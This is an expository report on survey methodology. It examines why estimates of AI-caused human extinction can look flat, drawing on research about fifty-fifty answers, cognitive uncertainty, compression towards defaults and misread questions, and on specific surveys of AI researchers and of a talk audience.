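The 128 people who read these clues as part of the story changed their reported probability after 76 per cent of the useless ones. Averaged over all the useless clues, the change was 14 percentage points. Many of these changes were to exactly 50, even when the person had been leaning strongly towards one suspect. A second group of 112 read the same story, but with each useless clue replaced by a message saying that there was no new information. They hardly ever went back to 50. A third group of 139 drew coloured balls from an urn, with white balls as the useless clues, and their results fell in between. Albertazzi and colleagues then worked out which rule best described each participant. Returning to 50 after useless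 clues, but otherwise responding sensibly to evidence, was the best description of 37 per cent of the people who read useless clues in the story, 22 per cent of those with the urn and 9 per cent of those who got the "no information" message.

These resets don't look accidental. When the next clue did name a suspect, people in the story and urn groups answered, on average, much as if they had started again from 50 rather than from their earlier view. The slider also had no starting position that could have drawn them to the middle.

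Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that an extra detail may make people doubt their reading of the evidence, but point out that this should only pull answers towards 50, not to exactly 50. They also suggest that people may have chosen 50 to avoid risk, because payment depended on how close the answer was to the truth and 50 earned the same whichever suspect was guilty. This motive wouldn't apply to surveys about AI, which don't pay respondents according to whether humanity dies out.

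The first suggestion might, if a survey describes its scenario in vivid but uninformative detail. But resetting doesn't necessarily make answers flat. Someone who gives 10 per cent for the death of a tenth of humanity, then reads a long paragraph about the death of everyone and writes 50, has raised their answer by 40 points. Resetting would produce flat answers only if the same person went to 50 on every version of the question.

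### What a fifth of fifties does to a survey

People who write 50 for every version distort the mean as much as people who answer at random, because random answers also average 50. Suppose a fifth of respondents write 50 and everyone else believes that one outcome has a 1 per cent chance and another 10 per cent. The means are then 10.8 and 18 per cent, so the second is only about two-thirds higher than the first, although most respondents believe that outcome is ten times as likely. Fifties are easier to see in the data than random answers because they all fall at one value.

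Some of the people who say 50 may mean it, so deleting every 50 could remove real estimates. Suppose that 80 of 100 respondents say 1 per cent and 20 say 50. The mean is 10.8 with the fifties and 1 without them. If Gouret's finding applied here, at least 13 of the 20 fifties would be uninformative and up to seven would be informative. Keeping seven gives a mean of 4.9, so the right figure could lie anywhere from 1 to 4.9. The uninformative proportion is probably higher for extinction than it was for share prices, where a 50 per cent chance of a rise is a reasonable belief.

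Answers of 50 usually distort medians less than means, as random answers do. But if many people answer well below 50 and almost as many answer well above it, a few answers of 50 can put the median at 50.

### The audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The surveys asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to restrain them. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent range.

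People chose from seven ranges, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Fischhoff and De Bruin's results suggest that written options should discourage fifty-fifty answers, but this label brings to mind the phrase that an explicit scale is supposed to keep out. Anyone looking for a middle answer could also find it easily, since it was the fourth of seven options.

The published totals set limits on how many people chose it. Before the talk, 51 of the 89 people (57 per cent) put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, and 38 put it lower. The median, which is the 45th answer from the bottom, fell in the middle range, so that range held at least seven people. It held at most 34, because with any more the average could not have reached the 50.5 per cent that Kestin and Soares report. The number was probably well below 34, because 34 would require nearly everyone above the middle range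 to have been almost certain of disaster.

The survey also asked people how confident they were in their answer, on a scale from 1, "Not at all confident (pure guess)", to 5, completely confident. Before the talk, the average was 2.72, and 17 per cent were very or completely confident. These figures mean that at most 27 of the 89 people called their answer a pure guess, and possibly none did. If only those people count as not knowing, then at most three in ten of all answers were fifty-fifty answers that meant "I don't know", and only if every guesser chose the middle range. Kestin and Soares report confidence for the whole audience and not for each range, so the number of guessers who chose the middle range could be anywhere from none to 27.

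Calling an answer a guess is also not quite the same as having no answer, since someone can lean firmly towards 80 per cent and still admit that any number for human extinction is a guess. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked people whether their number was a good estimate or they didn't know. That question would have come closer to identifying people with no answer.

If all the middle answers meant "don't know", leaving them out could move the median either way, depending on how many there were. If there were seven, 44 people remain above the middle range and 38 below, so the median rises above 60 per cent. If there were 34, only 17 remain above, and the median falls below 40 per cent. With 13, the groups above and below are the same size. A median in the middle range could therefore come from an audience whose actual beliefs were mostly high or mostly low.

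After the talk, the median rose to the range from 60 to 80 per cent and, judging by the totals, at most 13 people chose the middle range. Average confidence rose to 3.02. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher range than they had an hour earlier and none gave a lower one. This group also gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising probabilities and rising confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But some of the newcomers may have arrived with no belief and formed their first one during the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure could also have raised the answers, since the audience had just heard an argument that AI is deadly.

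The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 82 per cent of them reported at least moderate familiarity with its subject. Many could sincerely have believed the odds were about even, so a middle answer from them is weaker evidence of ignorance than the same answer from a random member of the public. The survey also covered only one outcome, with no time limit, so it can't show whether anyone's answers were flat.

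### Medians near 5 per cent

When AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023 and could write any number, their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Part of that mean may come from researchers who wrote 50 because they had no idea. If a tenth of them did, their answers contributed 5 points.

Answers of 50 can't account for the median. For a median to be 5, about half the respondents have to answer 5 or less. Even if a fifth of the sample gave 50, deleting them would only move the median to the answer 40 per cent of the way up the original list, which could easily be 5 too. A flat median at 5 has to come from people who write small numbers. Some of them may know as little as Chloe does and have settled on 5 because it sounds more sensible than 50, as Gouret's other empty answers suggest. Others may have a belief but doubt it, and shift their answer only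 part of the way towards the middle.

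## Cognitive uncertainty and answers drawn to the middle

Suppose Dan takes the same survey as Anna, Ben and Chloe. He twice reads the question about everyone dying, thinks for several minutes and arrives at 1 per cent. Then he doubts his answer. People who know far more about AI give much higher numbers, and he isn't sure that his "very unlikely" should be a 1, so he writes 4.

Dan has an estimate of his own, unlike Chloe, who wrote 50 because she had no idea. He has not been careless, but he has moved his estimate partway towards a number he feels safer with. If he does this for every version of the question, his answers will be closer together than his estimates.

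Economists call Dan's doubt cognitive uncertainty, which means a person's doubt about whether their answer is the right one for them. It differs from uncertainty about the world. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, but most people are quite sure that the probability of heads is 50 per cent. Specialists experience cognitive uncertainty too. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber admit that they aren't certain how much of their own money they should hold in shares.

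### Moving part of the way

Compression is the pull of answers towards a middle value, so that different true probabilities receive similar answers. In its simplest form,

answer = λ × considered estimate + (1 − λ) × default

The considered estimate is the answer the person reaches by thinking about the question, and the default is the answer they would have given before thinking about it. The weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far they rely on their own thinking. People report exactly what they worked out when λ is 1 and always give the default when it is 0, as Chloe does with 50.

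This can be a sensible way to answer. Someone who steps on unreliable bathroom scales and reads 10 kilos less than last week will assume that their real weight is somewhere in between. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, derive the weight in the same spirit:

λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₐ²)

Here σₐ² is the variance of the errors in a person's thinking, and σ₀² is the variance of the answers that seemed plausible to them beforehand. If the two are equal, λ is 0.5. If σₐ² is a bit more than twice σ₀², λ falls to 0.3.

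### How sure are you of that number?

The main evidence comes from *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023), which reports online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Participants gave a number and then, on the next screen, said how certain they were of it.

In the lottery experiment, people said how much a ticket was worth to them, such as one with a 10 per cent chance of paying $20. If someone said $4, Enke and Graeber asked how certain they were that the ticket was worth between $3.50 and $4.50 to them. An answer of 70 per cent counts as cognitive uncertainty of 30 per cent.

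The belief-updating experiment used two bags of red and blue balls. Suppose bag A holds 75 red balls out of 100, bag B holds 25, and the computer picks bag A one time in ten. If it then draws a red ball from the bag it picked, the probability that it picked bag A is 25 per cent. After giving their own estimate, people said how certain they were that the correct probability was within one percentage point of it.

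People reported some cognitive uncertainty about 83 per cent of the lottery prices and 93 per cent of the guesses about bags. The more they doubted an answer, the less it depended on the true probability. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, people with no doubt raised their price by about 7 per cent of the prize, while people who were 50 per cent unsure raised it by about 4 per cent.

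In Enke and Graeber's regression for the bags, when the correct answer was 10 per cent, people with no doubt said 27 on average and people who were 50 per cent unsure said 31. When the correct answer was 90 per cent, the averages were 83 and 70. So doubt went with higher answers at the low end and lower answers at the high end, as the formula predicts, but the difference at the low end was only 4 points. People who reported no doubt also gave answers that were too close to the middle, so something besides acknowledged doubt must have been flattening their answers.

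Low effort doesn't explain these results well. Comprehension questions and attention checks removed more than half of the people who tried to take part, and those who remained were unusually well paid. When Enke and Graeber divided the answers into four groups, from least to most doubt, each group responded less to the true probabilities than the one before it, so the effect doesn't come only from the difference between people who reported no doubt and everyone else.

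### Shares and inflation

Unlike the lotteries and bags, a survey on AI doesn't give people the facts they need to calculate an answer. Enke and Graeber's questions about the economy are closer to such a survey. Enke and Graeber asked 1,000 people for the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a certain amount a year later. The amount varied from person to person. For $127, the chance based on past returns was 75 per cent.

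Here, 97 per cent of people reported some doubt, and those with more doubt gave answers that varied less with the amount in the question. They overestimated the chance of outcomes that had been rare and underestimated the chance of common ones. Earlier experiments produced similar results for inflation and the distribution of incomes in the United States. Few people fear the S&P 500, so their probabilities can be flat for reasons that have little to do with fear.

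Each person saw only one amount, though, so they had nothing to compare it with. People who know little about shares would probably have been unsure and also had trouble telling a common return from a rare one. In that case ignorance explains both the doubt and the flat answers, and the doubt itself may have no effect on the answers. The same could be true of AI.

### Making the problem harder

To test whether difficulty causes compression, Enke and Graeber made some problems harder without changing the right answer. Instead of a 10 per cent chance of $20, people saw a chance of (7 × 6 / 2 − 11) per cent, which is also 10. Similar sums replaced the numbers in the bag problems. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 45 per cent for the lotteries and 48 per cent for the bags, and people's answers moved noticeably closer to the middle in both experiments.

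Another version drew the chance of winning at random from a narrow range around the original figure. This raised doubt by 23 per cent for the lotteries and again compressed the answers. A similar change to the bags raised doubt by 33 per cent and also compressed the answers.

These treatments are good evidence that difficulty flattens answers, but not that doubt does. Someone who skips the sum doesn't know the chance of winning and may reasonably name a price near the middle. Enke and Graeber take no position on whether awareness of possible mistakes changes people's answers or merely accompanies the mistakes. They also used the harder versions only for lotteries and bags, so the evidence for shares and inflation is only correlational.

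### One year and seven years

The closest evidence on time horizons concerns waiting for money or food. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (2022), Enke and Graeber had people choose between restaurant vouchers usable at different dates, or between hypothetical sums of money paid at different dates. They used these choices to work out how much a later payment was worth to each person today.

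People in such experiments usually seem very impatient about short delays and surprisingly patient about long ones. Compression could produce this pattern. Suppose someone would, on careful reflection, discount a payment by 20 per cent for each year of waiting, so that $100 is worth $80 today if it comes in one year and $21 if it comes in seven. If λ is 0.5 and the default is $50, they will answer $65 and $35.50. They look too impatient about the first payment and too patient about the second because they have treated the two delays as more alike than they believe they are.

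Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their choices treated different delays more alike. Impatience declined five times as much over longer delays in choices made with some doubt as in choices made with none. Adding an arithmetic problem made the pattern stronger here too. People also tend to be more impatient about a delay that starts today than about an equally long one that starts later. Enke and Graeber correctly predicted that doubt would be unrelated to this habit, because the length of the wait is the same in both cases.

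Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same pattern when people did similar calculations about payments that involved no delay. Temptation and impatience can't explain the pattern there, so the difficulty of the calculation is the most likely cause.

A respondent who treats one year and seven years as similar when money is at stake might well treat ten years and a hundred as similar when asked about AI. But valuing a delayed payment is a different task from judging whether something will happen within a period, and the evidence about forecasts is weaker.

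### Thirty experiments

In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke and colleagues looked for the same link between doubt and insensitivity in 30 experiments on topics including saving, voting, sharing money with another participant and training racehorses. Some 8,200 people made about 89,000 decisions. In each experiment, the researchers changed one number from round to round, such as the wage for a task or the interest rate on savings, and checked whether people responded less to it when they were less sure of their decision.

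People who were less sure of their answers responded less in 28 of the 30 experiments. The two exceptions were small and could easily be chance. The 2025 abstract called the link significant in 93 per cent of the experiments, but it reached the usual 5 per cent threshold in only 24. The later version (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026) kept the 93 per cent figure and dropped the word "significantly". On average, people who were 50 per cent unsure responded a third less than people with no doubt.

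In one of the two experiments that bear directly on flat answers, people said how much the government should be willing to spend on a disease that makes a given number of people very sick, from 1 to 100,000. According to the regression, people with no doubt wanted to spend about 11 times as much when there were 10 times as many patients, while people who were 50 per cent unsure wanted to spend only about 3.5 times as much. This is among the clearest results in the paper, and it suggests that doubt makes people less sensitive to the number of victims. But they were naming a sum of money rather than a probability, and someone who is bad at valuing lives can still see that the death of everyone is less likely than the death of a tenth of people.

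The other experiment asked people to forecast what a $100 investment would be worth at dates from a day to seven years ahead. Unsure people's forecasts rose somewhat less with time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for compression is therefore weak in the only one of the 30 experiments that asked for forecasts over different horizons.

Other results from the experiments also suggest that doubt is distinct from laziness. Enke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by ten in five of the experiments, which did not significantly change people's doubt or their insensitivity to the changing number. People who took longer over an experiment were slightly less sensitive to that number, whereas if laziness were the cause, those who hurried should have been the least sensitive.

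Doubt also depended heavily on the decision. When the researchers replaced people's doubt about each decision with their average doubt over the whole experiment, the estimated effect fell from 33 to about 9 per cent. A survey on AI would therefore have to ask people how sure they are after each probability they give, because one general question about confidence would miss most of the effect.

Direct comparison may help people spread their answers out. In follow-up studies of two of the tasks, people first said what they would do if the changing number were very small or very large, and they could see those answers when they made their real decisions. This made them more responsive to that number when dividing training time between two horses, but not when deciding how much to save. Showing respondents ten years and a hundred years side by side might therefore reduce compression without removing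 it.

### Where is the middle?

How flat a survey looks depends on λ and on the default. Suppose people are very unsure, with λ at 0.3, which is roughly the weight that Enke and Graeber's regression for the bags implies for someone with no confidence in their answer. These people think one outcome has a 1 per cent chance and another a 10 per cent chance.

| Considered estimate | Answer if the default is 50% | Rounded to the nearest 5 | Answer if the default is 5% | Rounded to the nearest 5 |
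|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.3% | 35% | 3.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 5% |

With either default, a gap of 9 percentage points between a person's estimates shrinks to 2.7 between their answers. With a default of 50, the second answer is only 8 per cent higher than the first, although the person considers that outcome ten times as likely. With a default of 5, it is 71 per cent higher. The answers differ in both cases, because any weight on the estimates leaves some difference. But if people also round to the nearest five, both answers become 5 when the default is 5.

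The experiments on bags would lead us to expect a default of about 50, since Enke and Graeber estimated it there at 52 per cent. For the lotteries, they estimated it at 40 to 43 per cent of the prize. But defaults like these can't produce the low medians in surveys of AI researchers, such as the 5 per cent from 2023. Even someone who considers catastrophe impossible will answer 5 if they give a tenth of the weight to a default of 50. To answer 5 or less, they must give their own estimate a weight (λ) of at least 0.9. With a λ of 0.9, estimates of 1 and 10 become answers of 5.9 and 14, so the answers are not flat.

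Compression can explain a median that stays near 5 only if many people have a default near 5. A minority of respondents may have a default of 50 without moving the median much.

Enke and Graeber say they have no general theory of where such defaults come from. Some psychologists think people start by dividing 100 per cent equally among the possibilities, which gives 50 per cent each for two bags and 10 per cent each for ten. Enke and Graeber tested this by raising the number of possibilities from two to ten, with mixed results. They also suggest that the default may partly be whatever answer makes sense on average in the situation. Many people probably think 5 per cent sounds sensible for a disaster that is unlikely but worth asking about in a survey.

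People may also take their default from someone else. In the experiments on delays, unsure participants were twice as likely as others to change their decision when professional economists advised them to. A respondent who has read that an Anthropic researcher puts the risk above 10 per cent may start from 10 per cent and adjust only a little, whatever period or number of deaths the question specifies.

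Compression can happen without emotion, but feelings could also supply the default. Enke and Graeber speculate that strong intuitions shape people's first reaction and that doubt determines how far they move away from it. If Dan first reacted to the question with dread, and dread suggested 5, then his answer of 4 partly reflects that dread and partly his own thinking.

### Choosing the default afterwards

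Compression can explain almost any answers if we choose the default after seeing them. The respondent at the beginning of this report said 10 per cent for ten years and 12 for a hundred. If their considered estimates were 10 and 65, as a constant risk would imply, the formula fits with a default of 10 and a λ of 0.04. If their estimates were 1 and 10, it fits just as well with a default of 12.6 and a λ of 0.22. We don't know what the estimates were, so we can't tell from these answers which version is right, or whether compression happened at all.

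Enke and Graeber avoided this problem in the laboratory. They used thousands of answers to estimate a single default for everyone in an experiment, letting λ fall as people reported more doubt. To do this, they needed to know the correct answers for the bags, and for the lotteries they had to assume how people weigh risk, but we don't have a correct probability of extinction.

An AI survey could still test the idea by asking about several outcomes, from ones most people consider very unlikely to ones they expect, with harder wording for a random half of the respondents. If the harder wording raises the low answers and lowers the high ones, the default lies between them, at the value where the wording makes no difference. If the same value then predicts the answers to new questions, that supports the account. If every question needs its own default, "compression" only describes the flat answers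 and doesn't explain them.

The harder wording would need care. If a survey replaced "ten years" with a sum that comes to ten, respondents who didn't work it out would give flat answers simply because they didn't know which period the question was about.

### When confusion looks like a pattern

Researchers can easily mistake confusion for something deeper, as a dispute over an experiment with boxes of money shows. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with riskless payments called mirrors. People imagined 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 held $25 and the rest were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while the mirror paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain.

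A mirror has an exact value, yet people made the same errors with mirrors that they are known to make with lotteries. They overvalued 10 per cent of $25 and undervalued 90 per cent of it. People who made bigger errors with mirrors also tended to make bigger errors with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what something is worth.

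Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blamed a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. In the remaining quarter, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries in the usual odd way. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10 per cent of $25 more highly than 90 per cent of it, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

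Simonsohn argues that people who don't understand a question tend to avoid the ends of the scale. On a scale from $0 to $25, their answers will mostly be too high when the right answer is $2.50 and too low when it is $22.50. These errors look like compression even if nobody has a default answer to move towards.

Oprea replied within weeks in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. He argues that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made far fewer mistakes as they went along. Among those who made no mistakes, the median value given to the mirrors was right, but the mean was still wrong in the expected direction. Their errors with mirrors still predicted their errors with lotteries. He adds that about three-quarters of all errors went in the expected direction, whether or not the people who had made mistakes were included.

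That last figure is weak evidence, because random answers would also err mostly in the expected direction. If most people understood the task and a minority guessed, we would expect the mean to be wrong and the median to be right. Oprea's correlation is harder to dismiss, but people who guess about mirrors presumably guess about lotteries as well. Simonsohn and his colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the mirrors, but difficulty may still affect how people value lotteries.

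Enke and Graeber's work is open to the same objection, which they partly accept. They point out that their formula also describes people who report their considered estimate with probability λ and otherwise give random answers that average out at the default. If λ is 0.3 and the default is 50, an estimate of 1 per cent then produces a mean of 35.3, as in the table. But the individual answers are very different. Someone who moves part of the way from the default towards their estimate writes about 35 for one question and 38 for the next, while someone who guesses might write 80 and then 15.

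Asking the same question twice would help to distinguish guessing from a consistent pull toward the middle. Enke and Graeber did this with some of their lotteries and bags, and people who were less sure changed their answers more, with correlations of about 0.3. Some of the compression in their averages therefore probably comes from guessing. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of it, because the medians of the less sure answers were also compressed, and a few guesses can't move a median far.

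However, some of Oprea's confused participants may not have been guessing. Simonsohn thinks some of them mistook the mirrors for lotteries. These people may have thought carefully and felt sure of their answers despite misreading the question.

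## Misreading the question

Erin takes the survey after Dan. One question is about the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, but she reads it as the chance that AI will ever kill everyone. She thinks carefully, answers 10 per cent and feels sure of her answer. The next question is about a hundred years instead of ten, but she misreads it the same way and writes 10 again.

Erin's 10 per cent may well be a considered belief, but about something the survey didn't ask. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2012), in *Respondents' Understanding of Survey Questions*, point out that people can misinterpret even well-formulated questions, and may then answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, say this happens more often than one might expect and is hard to notice with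 the usual ways of collecting data. Nobody could tell from Erin's two numbers alone whether she had misread the question or just copied her first answer.

### Four misreadings and the answers they produce

| Misreading | Sample question | What the respondent answers | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the time limit | What is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years? | Will AI ever kill everyone? | Same for every period, but lower for worse outcomes |
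| Ignoring a condition | Assume that AI better than humans at every task exists. What is the chance that it kills everyone? | What is the chance that AI kills everyone? | Same with and without the condition |
| Hearing "extinction" as "something terrible" | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century? | Will AI do something terrible this century? | Same for every death toll, but higher for longer periods |
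| Answering "how serious?" | How likely is it that AI kills everyone within ten years? | How bad would that be? | Same for every period, and as high or higher for worse outcomes |

Most of these misreadings flatten the probabilities in only some comparisons. Erin ignores the period, but she would still give a lower probability for the death of everyone than for the death of a tenth of people. To give the same probability for every period and every death toll, she would also have to take "extinction" to mean "something terrible".

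Respondents who answer "how serious?" instead of "how likely?" could flatten both comparisons through that mistake alone, if they think all these outcomes are as bad as anything can be. But they would presumably write numbers close to 100, so this misreading might explain some very high answers but can hardly explain a median of 5.

People can also notice the time limit but misunderstand it. A questionnaire by AI Impacts (2022), a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked how likely it was that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The figure for 20 years should include the first ten. A respondent might instead give separate figures for the first ten years, the next ten, and the twenty after that. Someone who thinks the machines have a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the first two periods would then write 10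 twice, when the second answer should be 20.

A few researchers may have misread a question this way in 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 196 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the period grew longer. Seven of the 196 gave answers that added up to 100, as they would if they were dividing the future into separate periods. Grace and colleagues treated falling probabilities as errors and removed them. Anyone who made the same mistake but wrote equal numbers would have stayed in the data, because equal numbers can be correct.

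Ignoring a condition matters when the condition would change the answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humans ever build such machines, and a 10 per cent chance that the machines kill everyone if they are built. This person should answer 10 per cent when told to assume that the machines exist and 5 per cent otherwise, but will answer 5 per cent both times if they ignore the assumption. Answers can also become flat across time if the condition contains the date. A survey might tell one group to assume that the machines arrive by 2030 and another that they arrive in 2090, then ask both for the chance of extinction by 2100. If people ignore the dates, the two groups will give similar answers.

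Grace and colleagues included a condition of this kind in their 2023 survey. They asked researchers to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. The survey's extinction question, which made no such assumption, had the same median but a higher mean of 16.2 per cent. If anything, the assumption should have raised the answers, since a world without such machines is presumably safer from AI. But having to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes may have lowered them, and the assumption makes little difference to people who expect the machines to arrive anyway. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone ignored the assumption.

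There is some direct evidence that researchers think of outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys reports that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. These respondents may have read the questions correctly, because one question gave extinction only as an example and the others added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thinking of other disasters would be a misreading if the survey had asked only about human extinction.

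### Why people lose part of a question

In everyday conversation, people work out what a speaker wants partly by assuming that the speaker is being clear and relevant, is saying as much as the listener needs and no more, and is saying only what they believe and have evidence for. The philosopher Paul Grice described these assumptions as four maxims. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that people bring the same assumptions to surveys and experiments.

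If a friend asks whether it will rain in the next hour, we may answer "take an umbrella", because we have guessed why they want to know. Similarly, a survey respondent who guesses that the researchers want to know whether AI is dangerous may answer that question and treat "within ten years" as a detail. The friend can correct a wrong guess, but a survey respondent rarely gets that help. Schwarz notes that a well-trained interviewer may explain a question only by saying "Whatever it means to you", and someone filling in a form alone may have nobody to ask.

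However, Schwarz's argument also gives a reason to doubt that people overlook clauses such as "within ten years". If they assume that everything in a question is relevant, they should make more use of the clause. Schwarz says this assumption is why people tend to rely on uninformative details that an experimenter gives them. Grice's maxims are therefore a better explanation for why respondents might mistake a question's purpose than for why they would overlook part of it.

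Research on comprehension helps more with overlooked words. Respondents misunderstand familiar words as well as technical terms and complicated sentences. Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues, in *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, cite earlier work in which respondents often misunderstood even "you" and "children". In their own experiment, they gave people a definition of residence or disability and asked them to classify invented cases. Some definitions matched the word's everyday meaning and others departed from it. People seemed able to keep the unusual definition of residence separate from the everyday one, but with disability they seemed to fall back on the everyday meaning.

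Tourangeau and colleagues then tried unfamiliar labels, such as "enumeration unit" for a residence. More people consulted the definition, but many still relied on the everyday meaning, especially for disability.

Respondents face a similar demand when a survey defines "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Some will probably keep using the word for anything terrible, so their answers won't change if another version of the survey raises the threshold to half. Calling the outcome "Event B" might lead more of them to check the definition, but probably not all.

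Survey designers can find some of these problems in advance through think-aloud interviews, in which people say what they think each question means as they answer it. AI Impacts tested its questions this way, but some of the results are still puzzling. In 2023, the combined forecast of AI researchers was a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close.

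The survey told people to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Based on their testing of the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway when asked about occupations. They also mention other possible causes. For example, people forecast several specific jobs before they forecast all occupations, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But if adoption is the explanation, AI experts overlooked an explicit instruction in a survey about their own field. Misreading would then have created a difference between answers that should have been similar, so it doesn't always make answers flat.

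### Seeing only one version

People may read a whole question and still not see which part the researcher cares about. Schwarz finds this problem in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told some people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read about a man who ignored politics and enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Both groups thought he was probably an engineer, and the mix of professions made no difference.

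The share of engineers in each group should have made a big difference to the answers. If a man with a given description is 50 per cent likely to be an engineer in the first group, he should be about 84 per cent likely to be one in the second. But Schwarz points out that the instructions stressed the psychologists' work, and that each participant judged several descriptions while the mix stayed the same. Participants could reasonably conclude that the descriptions were what mattered. The answers stayed flat even though the subject was not frightening, partly because the share of engineers seemed like background information.

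Evaluability, the idea behind Hsee's music dictionaries, suggests that the same thing can happen in a survey on AI. Suppose everyone in a sample, if asked about both periods, would give extinction a 2 per cent chance within ten years and a 10 per cent chance within a hundred. The researcher asks half of them only about ten years and the other half only about a hundred. Without the other period for comparison, neither seems especially long or short for the end of humanity, so both groups read the question as something like "in the foreseeable future" and answer 5 per cent. The two groups give the same answer even though everyone in them believes the risk is five times as high over the longer period.

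Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers an extinction question with a hundred-year limit, and asked another group the same question without a limit. The median answer was 5 per cent in both groups, but each researcher could still have quite different beliefs about the two periods.

Researchers do pay attention to time when they see two periods together. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they had to assume that machines had overtaken humans at every task, then estimate the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median was 20 per cent for two years and 80 per cent for thirty. For machines becoming vastly better than humans at all professions, it rose from 10 to 50 per cent. This isn't a test of evaluability, because no group saw only one of the periods, and the questions weren't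 about extinction.

Grice's maxims also suggest why people who see both versions may adjust their answer just because the question has changed. People don't normally ask for information they already have, so a respondent who has just given a figure for ten years may assume the researcher expects a different one for a hundred.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording can affect people's answers even when two questions ask for the same forecast. Respondents may be given a number of years and asked how likely an event is within that time, or given a probability and asked how many years it would take to reach it. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening within 40 years should answer "50 per cent" when given 40 years and "40 years" when given 50 per cent.

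In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and gave each version of the question to a different group. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the groups' answers didn't match on any of the forecasts. The 2023 survey repeated the comparison, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports its medians.

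| What machines can do better and more cheaply than humans | Survey | Median time until the chance reaches 50% | Other group's median chance within that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2016 | 40 years | 30% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 2016 | 50 years | 10% |
| Every task | 2023 | 20 years | 30% |

Dread probably doesn't explain these gaps, because both groups were thinking about the same event. The gaps also appear in much duller forecasts. In the 2023 survey, people asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50 per cent. Of those who had to name a year instead, about 85 per cent thought the chance would reach 50 per cent by 2043.

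These results show that a stated probability depends partly on which number the survey supplies and which one the respondent has to find. They don't show that either group misread its question, and nobody knows which version produces more accurate forecasts.

Perhaps people adjust their answers too little when the number they are given changes. People asked for probabilities would then give probabilities that are too close together, and people asked for dates would give dates that are too close together. If so, probabilities of catastrophe might look flat partly because surveys ask for probabilities. The 2023 medians don't settle this. Researchers who supplied probabilities for every task gave 10, 30 and 50 per cent for 10, 20 and 40 years. Those who supplied dates gave 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. If we draw straight lines between those points, the second group's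 chance rises from about 23 per cent at 10 years to 77 per cent at 40. That is a bigger rise than the first group's in percentage points, but a smaller one as a ratio.

A survey on extinction could still try asking for dates instead of probabilities. Someone who writes 10 per cent for any period might give very different years for when the total risk will reach 5 per cent and 20 per cent.

### When the analyst misreads

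People who report surveys can misread the questions too. Murphy and colleagues' panel of AI specialists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the chance that the average expert gave it.

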